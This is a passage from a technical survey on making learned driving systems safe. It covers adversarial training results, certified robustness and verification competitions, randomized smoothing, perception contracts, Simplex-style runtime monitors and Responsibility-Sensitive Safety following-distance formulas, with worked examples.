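| One fixed adversary, with a penalty for departing from the original driving style | 2,490 | 55 | 3.3 s |
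| One adversary that keeps learning, with the same penalty | 1,150 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 25 adversaries that keep learning, with the same penalty | 78 | 0 | 2.0 s |

The second controller avoided every collision by staying an average of 585 metres behind the car ahead, which would make it useless in traffic. The third had adapted so closely to its one opponent that new adversaries made it crash in nearly every episode. Training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by 90 percent without harming ordinary driving. Training against 50 resulted in 320 collisions, perhaps because the same total amount of training was divided among more adversaries.

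This is good evidence that hardening need not reduce everyday performance. But the task was simple, the network had only three inputs and no camera, and the 78 remaining collisions were all avoidable.

### A robot that drove worse

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested a wheeled carrier robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognised the hand gestures that switch following on and off. The researchers trained three versions of this network, with attack limits of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps, and tried each in seven scenarios. The versions with limits of 0 and 1 each misread 2 gestures, and the version with a limit of 2 misread 18.

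The third version had gained almost no robustness in return. On its own training images, it withstood attacks of two steps only 32.5 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing among three gestures.

A second network turned lidar distances into movement commands. With ordinary training it completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it. The researchers then trained it with a mathematical guarantee that it would never drive forward when an obstacle was within 20 centimetres. Under three increasingly strict definitions of an obstacle, it completed 5, 4 and 0 of the seven.

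They distinguish three kinds of error that such training can cause. A transient error is an isolated wrong answer among correct answers to similar inputs. A systematic error affects all inputs, as when a car always steers slightly to the left. A conditional error affects one region of inputs. The gesture network's errors were transient, while the lidar network's were conditional and occurred only when the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covered.

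Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely they drive a robotaxi. Tracking software can compensate for an isolated missed detection, but not for a conditional error that lasts as long as the car is beside a queue of vehicles.

In 2023, Lechner and colleagues checked whether earlier findings still held with newer techniques. They tested 456 models on three tasks, including one in which a network steered from camera images in a simulator built on recorded drives. Each driving model completed 200 runs in conditions its training had covered (summer and winter) and 200 in conditions it had not (autumn and night).

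Most models with ordinary training drove all 200 familiar runs without leaving the road. No model trained with the larger attack limits drove safely, and no adversarially trained model coped with autumn and night. The newer techniques improved accuracy and robustness by single-digit percentages, while the harm from adversarial training was about ten times as large. The runs tested ordinary driving, so they show how much adversarial training harmed it but not how many crashes the training would have prevented under attack.

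### What driving models have gained since

Recent research has had more success with adversarial traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) shows why this work is needed. It tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in over 500 recorded traffic segments. Both drove well in steady traffic but much worse when surrounding vehicles cut in, braked suddenly or merged aggressively.

Mei and colleagues argue that earlier training methods used too many scenes in which a crash was unavoidable. If another car will hit the controller's car from the side whatever the controller does, every action receives the same penalty, so the controller cannot learn which action is better and may just become overcautious. The researchers therefore trained their scene generator to favor dangerous scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive. A second program predicted which scenes the controller was currently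 most likely to fail in, and training concentrated on those.

They trained the controllers on 382 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, each nine seconds long, and tested them on 98 others in simulation.

| Training scenes | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| With adversarial scenes from an older method | 15.95% | 35.77% |
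| With solvable adversarial scenes | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| With solvable scenes chosen for the controller's current weaknesses | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Here hardening also improved everyday driving. A plausible reason is that sharp cut-ins also happen in normal traffic, so practising them teaches the controller to drive better. But a computed pixel pattern almost never occurs by chance, and learning to resist it may mean giving up useful cues. Whether hardening improves or worsens everyday driving therefore depends on what the adversary can change.

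The improvement is real but starts from a low level of performance. A crash rate of 11.8 percent in nine-second scenes is one crash every 76 seconds of driving. The difference between the first and last rows is about seven of the 98 scenes. These rates are not predictions for a commercial robotaxi.

Two other papers also report improvements, with qualifications. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a controller hardened with a newer scene generator completed 77 percent of its route in ordinary traffic, compared with 67 percent for one hardened with the older method. Its collision rate was 16 percent instead of 18, a difference within the margin of error. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports 30 to 37.5 percent fewer failures in scenes held back from training, but the controller also drove more conservatively in them.

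There is much less evidence on camera attacks. According to *AD²*, the robustness of end-to-end systems to attacks while they are driving has received "very limited investigation". *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method for hardening the part of a robot-control model that processes images. The method alternates between improving an adversarial patch and adjusting the network, and periodically restarts the patch from random pixels so that the network does not adapt to just one patch. A robotaxi developer could try this method, but would have to show that the car still drives well afterwards.

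### When hardening costs more than it saves

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary driving, so even a small rise in everyday errors can outweigh a large gain in robustness. Suppose a fleet has 132 injury crashes a year, about the rate of Waymo's fleet in early 2026, and each altered stop sign stays up for a day and causes one injury crash. Suppose hardening the network prevents three quarters of the sign-related crashes but makes everyday injury crashes 5 percent more common.

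| | 4 altered signs a year | 20 altered signs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 3 | 15 |
| Additional everyday crashes | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Overall effect | 3.6 more crashes | 8.4 fewer crashes |

The two effects balance at 6.6 ÷ 0.75 = 8.8 signs a year. If hardening made everyday crashes only 1 percent more common, they would balance at fewer than two signs a year.

Nobody can reliably forecast how many signs people will alter, but the company can estimate the other two figures through simulation and track tests. The assessor can then judge whether nine altered signs a year is plausible, which is easier than judging robustness in the abstract. The company has to base its estimates on how the whole car drives, because a loss of detection accuracy may greatly affect the number of crashes or not affect it at all, depending on where the errors occur.

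Fewer crashes overall may also not be enough for approval. In the second case, the fleet has about seven additional crashes a year in ordinary traffic. If a competent and careful driver would have avoided them, they count against the car under the UN rules, regardless of how many attacks it withstands.

### The best benchmark scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for networks built to resist small changes to images. It measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks designed to change its answer. Bunzel compared 186 of its entries with ordinary networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000.

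| Benchmark | Attack limit (brightness steps) | Best ordinary network, no attack | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest network in this comparison is from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network first for CIFAR-10, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

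The most robust network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The system that came closest to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and it was 4.3 points less accurate.

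A robust accuracy of 75 percent means the attack succeeds on one image in four. At ten images a second, that would be about 9,000 errors an hour, roughly a trillion times ISO 26262's strictest hardware target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

That ratio does not fairly measure the gap. The benchmark counts errors per image under constant attack, while the target counts dangerous failures per hour of normal operation and applies only to random hardware faults. Most single-image errors do no harm in a car. The benchmark's attacker can also change every pixel, which is impossible with a sticker. On the other hand, a sticker can change the pixels it covers by far more than 8 steps, and finding a half-hidden child in a street is harder than choosing among ten categories.

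A better comparison assumes that an attack takes place. For the earlier fleet of 5,000 robotaxis, the hardware target allows one dangerous failure every four years. Suppose every successful attack is dangerous. The fleet could then meet the target with one attack every four years if its network always failed under attack, or one a year if the network failed a quarter of the time. On these assumptions, the best robust training known from the benchmark lets the fleet meet the target under four times as many attacks. This is useful, but a quarter of attacks would still cause dangerous failures.

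Even a factor of four may be too optimistic. The benchmark averages over all images, but an attacker can look for the one in four that are vulnerable and attack only those.

### The case for scale and data

Defenders of learned systems reply that these weaknesses will shrink as networks and datasets grow. The theory behind this includes a proof, cited by Lechner and colleagues, that a network can fit its training examples with about as many weights as there are examples, but needs at least *n* × *d* weights to vary smoothly between them, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of values in each. A network that varies smoothly is harder to fool with small changes to its input. Taken literally, the proof means that a million camera images of 160 by 48 pixels in three colours would require 23 billion weights, though the image sizes and training sets of real vehicles differ widely.

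Their experiments partly support the theory. The larger driving networks performed better under heavy adversarial training than the smallest one, and in gesture recognition, the largest model of each type was the most robust. They thought even larger models with better training methods might close the gap entirely. Their largest driving network had 7.7 million weights, so its failures are weak evidence about much larger networks.

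Benchmark results also show progress. According to Bunzel, hardened ImageNet networks published in 2019 were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network of the time. For those published in 2024, the difference was 14 points.

*STEP* (2025) tested four programs that predict other road users' movements. Three lost less accuracy under attack when trained on a large, varied dataset than when trained on a smaller one consisting of roundabouts. The fourth did not, so the program's design must also matter. Because the datasets differed in both size and variety, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

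Scale can also create new weaknesses. GPT-4o was easier to mislead with written signs than the smaller InternVL, probably because it read better. More recorded driving is also unlikely to include attacks that nobody has tried yet. The evidence gives reason to hope that larger networks will lose less accuracy when developers harden them, but not to assume that they will become robust without hardening.

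### Attacks outside the training limits

Adversarial training prepares a network for input changes up to a limit the developer sets, but an attacker can exceed that limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network design had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47 percent at a limit of 8 brightness steps, 22 percent at 16 and 11 percent at 32. Random guessing among the ten categories would give 10 percent.

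An attacker can also alter an image in other ways, such as changing a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench networks against attacks whose size is measured in three ways, and argues that testing with only one measure can miss the worst failures. None of these measures suits an attack that uses a written sign to tell a driving model to proceed.

Kuutti and colleagues describe earlier work in which a controller learned to counter one adversarial agent, but researchers then trained new ones that exposed other weaknesses. An assessor should therefore ask for tests with new adversaries trained against the controller's final version, since tests with the adversaries used in training mainly show that the controller learned to counter those.

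Robust training gives no guarantee, even within the chosen limit. The software in step 2 searches for the most harmful change but may not find it, in which case the network trains on a weaker attack. Tests after training can miss the most harmful change too. Lechner and colleagues note that, for networks of the usual size, checking every allowed change to even one image would take impractically long. To rule out a missed attack, engineers need a mathematical proof that covers all the allowed changes at once.

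## Proving properties of a neural network

A mathematical proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester or attacker has thought of. Certified robustness means a proof that the output stays the same, or within bounds, for every change to an input up to a certain size. For example, a proof could show that a detector still registers a child between queuing cars in a given camera image after any alteration that changes no brightness value by more than 8 steps out of 255.

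Engineers can derive such a guarantee from the network's weights or from its outputs for noisy copies of the image. They can also prove properties of the whole car's movement, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know but requires assumptions about the vehicle and the road.

### Checking the network's weights

To check a property, engineers specify a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. A program called a verifier then looks for an input in the set that breaks the condition. It finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

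A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver has fixed which neurons output zero, the network is linear and easy to check exactly. But each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to rule out many at once.

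Bound propagation does this by calculating limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a toy detector has one input, a brightness *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons:

*a* = max(0, 3*x* − 1) and *b* = max(0, 2*x* − 0.5)

The detector's score is *a* − *b* + 0.35, and it reports a pedestrian if the score is positive. Over the whole input range, *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest score these limits allow is 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.35 = −0.15, so they do not prove that the detector always reports the pedestrian. This lower bound is too loose because it combines the lowest *a*, which occurs at *x* = 0.4, with the highest *b*, which occurs at *x* = 0.6, and *x* cannot have both values at once.

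The verifier can split the range at 0.5 and repeat the calculation. The calculated minimum score is 0.05 in the lower half and 0.15 in the upper half, which proves the property. Better verifiers also store each limit as a formula in *x*. This lets them simplify *a* − *b* to *x* − 0.5 and obtain the true minimum score, 0.25, without splitting the range.

### What verifiers have proven

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five inputs, which describe the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and recommends a turn. One property was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

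These networks are now a standard test in a yearly competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets of problems. The previous year's had 8 teams and 25 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows some results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting.

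| Networks | Weights in each | Properties | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Generated camera images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the number of weights. The verifier proved every property it was asked to check for the photograph classifier, by far the largest network in the table, but none for the much smaller traffic sign networks. In 36 of the 45 traffic sign cases, it found an altered image that the network misclassified, so most of these failures were due to defects in the networks rather than a slow verifier. One of these networks classifies 96 percent of German test signs correctly.

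The competition also includes an object detector based on the YOLO design. It has a much smaller network as its main part, was hardened with adversarial training, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved was that after any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This is progress for driving perception, but a camera image with a million brightness values has over 120 times as many inputs as the images used here.

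Networks designed to be easy to verify are also much less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, one of the best such networks classifies 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly. For 35.5 percent of images, a verifier can prove that the answer is right and stays the same under every change of up to 8 brightness steps. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison classified 93.6 percent of images correctly without an attack and 75.3 percent under attack at the same limit. These figures are higher partly because that network was tested against only four known attacks, while a proof covers every possible one. Even so, a developer who insisted on proof would have to accept a network that misclassifies over 40 percent of unaltered images.

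Verifiers can be wrong too. In the competition, eight of the 13 verifiers had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, even though an incorrect answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. The winner had one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

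Rounding causes a subtler problem, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. In a set of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, the winning verifier claimed 34 proofs while two others claimed 17 refutations, so at least one property was reported as both proved and refuted. The competition's rules allow this if a counterexample breaks the condition only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. An assessor should therefore ask for a safety margin larger than the rounding error and, where possible, a proof that a second program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

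### Smoothing a network with noise

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot much change how often each answer appears. The method does not require analyzing the network's weights.

The guarantee is a radius. An attacker's change has to be larger than this to alter the answer. Its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, use the formula

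*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common answer, and *p*₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the second answer has all the remaining probability, the formula simplifies to *r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network answers "stop sign" for 99 percent of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies with the right answer from those with the wrong one. If 99 percent of the copies are on the right side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from their centre, and an attacker has to move the centre that far before half of the copies get the wrong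 answer.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of size 1.16 evenly over them, each value changes by 1.16 ÷ √150,528 = 0.003, which is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The random noise has a size of about 194, so the network tolerates random changes 167 times larger than the attacker's changes that the guarantee covers.

A sticker that changes 5 percent of the values, or 7,526 of them, by 0.5 each has a size of √7,526 × 0.5 = 43, which is 37 times the radius. With changes of 0.5, the guarantee covers a sticker of at most one pixel.

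The smoothed network may well withstand the sticker, because the radius is only a lower limit on the change an attacker needs. But the guarantee provides no evidence about stickers of a realistic size, and adding more noise cannot practically extend it to them. The software has to estimate *p*₁ by sampling, and even if the network classified 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the radius at 99.9 percent confidence would be 3.8 times the noise. A radius large enough to cover the sticker would require noise of about 11 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the sign unrecognisable to anyone.

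Smoothing also takes time. A car that processes ten images a second, using 1,000 noisy copies of each, would have to run its network 10,000 times a second.

### Guarantees built for stickers

Other methods assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but in any way. Derandomized smoothing has the network classify one narrow strip of the image at a time and counts each answer as a vote. For example, the strips might be 19 pixels wide, with one starting at each of the image's 224 columns and wrapping round at the edge. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5 percent of the image and touches at most 50 + 19 − 1 = 68 strips. In the worst case, all 68 votes switch from the leading answer to the next, reducing the lead by 136. If "stop sign" wins by 190 votes to 34, a lead of 156, no sticker of this size can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

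This fits the attack much better, but the network is less accurate because it must recognise a sign from a strip 19 pixels wide. Two such stickers in different places could switch 136 votes, and the guarantee would no longer hold. PatchCleanser, another method for classifiers, moves masks across the image so that at least one hides the whole sticker, then checks whether the answers agree. ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detectors, because a sticker could make them miss an object. To relate such a guarantee to real driving, an assessor can work out how large the sticker would appear from the distance at which the car must start braking.

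### Proofs about the moving car

A guarantee that the network's answer stays the same can be stricter than necessary, since some wrong answers do no harm. It can also be insufficient, because a correct answer does not prevent a crash if the car is already going too fast. Closed-loop verification therefore treats the controller, the vehicle and the road as one system.

Suppose a car is *e* metres from the centre of its lane. Its controller steers it back at a sideways speed of 0.5*e* metres per second, and wind can push it outwards at up to 0.2 metres per second. The lane leaves one metre of room on each side.

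Engineers can compute a reachable set, which contains every position the car could be in after each step. If the car's offset *e* from the lane centre is between −1 and 1 metres, a tenth of a second later the car is at most 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 metres from the centre. The new range lies inside the old one, so repeating the step can never take the car out of its lane. Real vehicles need more variables, and rounding up at each step can inflate the set until it includes crashes that could never happen.

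A barrier function proves the same result without calculating the car's path over time. It is positive where the car is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. Here the function can be 1 − *e*². At *e* = 1 the car moves inwards at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres per second or more, so the function rises at a rate of at least 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Because the function always rises at the boundary, the car cannot leave the safe region.

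In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) trained a second neural network to find a suitable function for a learned controller. They divided the space near the boundary into small cells and checked whether the function rises in each one. They added the states that failed the check to the training data and started again, up to 587 times. They call the result an almost-barrier because part of the boundary remains uncertified.

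| Simulated vehicle | Target speed | Variables in the barrier | Share of boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | 3 | 99.05% |
| Model with tyre slip and inertia | 10 m/s | 2 | 86.4% |
| Racing simulator (TORCS) | 20 m/s | 2 | 91.14% |

The percentages measure the area of the boundary, not the probability of staying safe, because a controller could in principle leave through the same uncertified gap on every lap. The method is useful because it locates these gaps, so a warning system can react before the car reaches one.

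The second model has five variables, but its barrier uses only the distance and angle from the path. Dividing each variable's range into 150 intervals produces 22,500 cells for two variables and would produce 76 billion for all five. Qin and colleagues also estimated the vehicle's motion from samples instead of deriving it from equations, and their tracks had no obstacles or overtaking vehicles. Their results don't cover traffic or cameras, but they are good evidence that engineers can analyse a learned path-tracking controller.

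In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer prove, without analyzing the network, that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when it would still have room to brake after its next reaction interval. The same proof covers a learned controller restricted to actions that meet this condition. They insist on accounting for every possible disturbance, since one with a 5 percent probability may still occur on a long drive. However, the proof requires an accurate model of the car's physics and assumes that the obstacle's position is known.

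### What a pedestrian looks like in pixels

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but a robotaxi has to work out an obstacle's position from sensor data. To prove that its detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one. Nobody has such a formula, which could itself be used as the detector, and a faster verifier would not provide one.

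Researchers usually settle for taking a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and proving that small changes to its pixels, up to a fixed limit, do not alter the network's answer. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but almost all of them look like the original photograph. If the pedestrian raises her arm, many pixels change by much more than the limit, and the proof no longer applies. Repeating the proof for 10,000 photographs still leaves out most of the images a car could encounter on the road.

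Engineers can also try to prove properties about more natural changes than pixel noise. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns movements of an indoor robot's camera, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties. But these properties cover movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 17 mph and taking ten images a second moves about 76 centimetres between images, which is 76,000 times as far.

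A second network that generates images can also stand in for the missing formula. In the competition's problems on generated camera images, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the distance recognised in the image matches the distance requested for every combination of these inputs within a small range. A similar set combines an image generator with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, and several verifiers settled all 60 of its properties, proving 59 of them. These proofs cover changes that matter to a driver or pilot, but only for images that the generator can produce. They would not cover a child half hidden by a car if the generator had never learned to draw one.

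### Assuming a limit on perception errors

Engineers can assume a limit on the perception software's error, called a perception contract, and then prove that the car is safe whenever the error stays within that limit. They then don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the displayed speed at least 5 mph below the speed limit.

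In the lane example, suppose the camera's estimate of the car's position can be wrong by up to *D* metres. When the car is at the edge of its one-metre margin, the estimate may place it only 1 − *D* metres from the centre. The controller then steers it back at 0.5 × (1 − *D*) metres per second. If *D* is below 0.6, this exceeds the 0.2 metres per second at which the wind pushes the car, so the car stays in its lane. The proof doesn't require a description of lane markings in pixels.

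*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) sets two conditions for a contract. The contract must include every output that the real perception software produces in a stated part of the environment, and the car must remain safe for every output in the contract. Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically. They check the first against recorded inputs and outputs, because the software and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyse.

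The limit on perception errors comes from data, so the evidence for it is statistical. Suppose the position error stays below 60 centimetres in each of 3,000 independent test images. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one image in 1,000 exceeds the limit in similar conditions. At ten images a second, that still allows up to 36 violations an hour. Recorded driving contains few independent images because successive ones are so alike.

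Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who helped develop perception contracts, told Quanta Magazine that the guarantee is statistical. His team has used the method for lane keeping and for landing aircraft, and the magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) demonstrates safe control with learned contracts but uses a deliberately simple controller.

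Lane keeping and runway alignment suit the method because the error is a distance or an angle. A pedestrian whom the detector misses has no estimated position, so there is no error in metres to limit. A contract for the half-hidden child would have to state how soon the software must detect her after she becomes visible, and how long it may then lose her. Developers need the same information about gaps in detection for the safety standards.

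### Carrying a guarantee from image to steering

Data from ordinary driving cannot support a contract that must hold against attackers, so Yang and colleagues replaced part of this evidence with smoothing. Their network estimates the tyres' grip from a camera image, and the controller uses the estimate to choose a speed and steering response. An attacker could make a snowy road look sunny so that the car goes too fast. The guarantee permits the network to mistake a sunny road for a snowy one, because that only slows the car down.

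They ran attacks on simulated images and on two sets of real recordings. When the network estimated grip as a number, the attack raised their measure of instability from 0 to 200 on all three datasets. With smoothing, instability stayed at 0, and the car's speed fell by only about 1 percent compared with ordinary driving without an attack. When the network classified the weather or road surface, smoothing reduced instability without eliminating it. On the simulated images, it fell from 200 to 6.4.

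This shows that a guarantee about images can extend to steering without making the car uselessly slow. But the proof for numerical estimates assumes a limit on the network's error before any attack. The researchers assigned each image a grip value based on its weather or surface label instead of measuring the road's grip, so a patch of black ice on a sunny day would violate the assumption even without an attack. For the classifying version with noise of 0.5, the certified radii were between 1.06 and 1.19, too small to cover the sticker in the earlier calculation.

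### When to rely on a proof

The best argument for proof is that no later discovery within its scope can overturn it. In the simulated stop sign tests, either a correct proof covering all such patterns would have ruled out a successful attack by the redesigned pattern, or the attempt to find a proof would have exposed the weakness. Proof is most useful for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities, such as the motorway controller that Kuutti and colleagues hardened. Closed-loop verification might find that controller's remaining failures systematically.

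A proof can also show how much error a component is allowed, which the standards leave engineers to derive. In the lane example, the proof sets the limit at 60 centimetres before anyone has trained the network. Engineers can then test the camera software against a limit known to matter for the car's safety.

The argument against relying on a proof is that it covers fewer conditions than a car meets on the road. A certificate for changes of 8 brightness steps does not apply to fog, a second sticker or a sign with a written command. After retraining, engineers must repeat any proof based on the weights and collect new evidence for any perception contract. Dragos Margineantu, an AI technologist at Boeing who works with Mitra's team, told Quanta Magazine that the hard part is determining the uncertainty in their own estimates. "Most errors happen when we do things that we think we know," he said.

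An assessor therefore needs to know how often the proof's assumptions will fail on the road. Suppose they fail once in 1,000 hours of driving, and one such failure in a hundred leads to a crash. The crash rate is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262, even if the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can reduce that rate by making the assumptions fail less often or by making the car safer when they do.

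## Limiting the harm a learned controller can do

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can still let it drive if a simpler part of the car can overrule it. They then have to verify only the simpler part and the switch between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach as a complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

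### A verified backup for an unverified driver

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
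- a safe controller, which is simple and only has to keep the machine out of danger;
- a runtime monitor, which determines which of the two is in control.

Similarly, a safety cage, such as the battery monitor Skoglund and colleagues used, blocks the learned component's output with fixed limits.

Koopman and Wagner proposed assigning every safety requirement to a monitor that doesn't use machine learning. If the monitor works, a mistake by the learned controller makes the car stop, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. They reported success with this approach, for example in shutting down an unmanned vehicle that went too fast. Speed is an easy case because a single number separates safe from unsafe. They warned that engineers have to be clever in defining "safe" for anything else.

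The monitor must switch to the backup before the car is in danger, because the backup needs room to act. Engineers therefore calculate the set of states from which the backup can still keep the car safe, and the monitor switches at the edge of that set. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that early Simplex designs used a very conservative set, which took control away from the better controller unnecessarily. Their design checks every command and replaces only those that break its safety rules. Because their model includes random behaviour, such as unpredictable speed changes by the car ahead, the design guarantees a probability of staying safe rather than certainty.

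In self-driving cars, the monitor often checks a whole planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes these checks as covering collision risk, the space other road users could reach, the edges of the road, and whether a fallback manoeuvre would still be possible.

### A following distance with a proof

A monitor needs a precise rule for when to take over. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving chips and software. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas and aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway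 cannot stop them from hitting it.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The safe distance must be long enough even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. ρ is the response time, and *a* is the highest acceleration during it. *b* is the guaranteed braking of the car behind, and *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

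Suppose both cars are going 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The car behind covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then going 21 metres per second and needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

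The proof shows that each safe moment is followed by another. While the gap exceeds the safe distance, no collision is possible. If the gap shrinks to that distance, the car responds as the rule requires, and the formula ensures that it either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead. The proof holds only while the other driver stays within the assumed limits, and the safe distance depends heavily on those limits.

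| Assumption changed in the example | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 s |
| The car behind guarantees braking at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 0.6 s |
| The response takes 1 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

More cautious assumptions cover more of what could happen, but they require the car to leave larger gaps, which slow traffic and make other cars more likely to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the values for these assumptions, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

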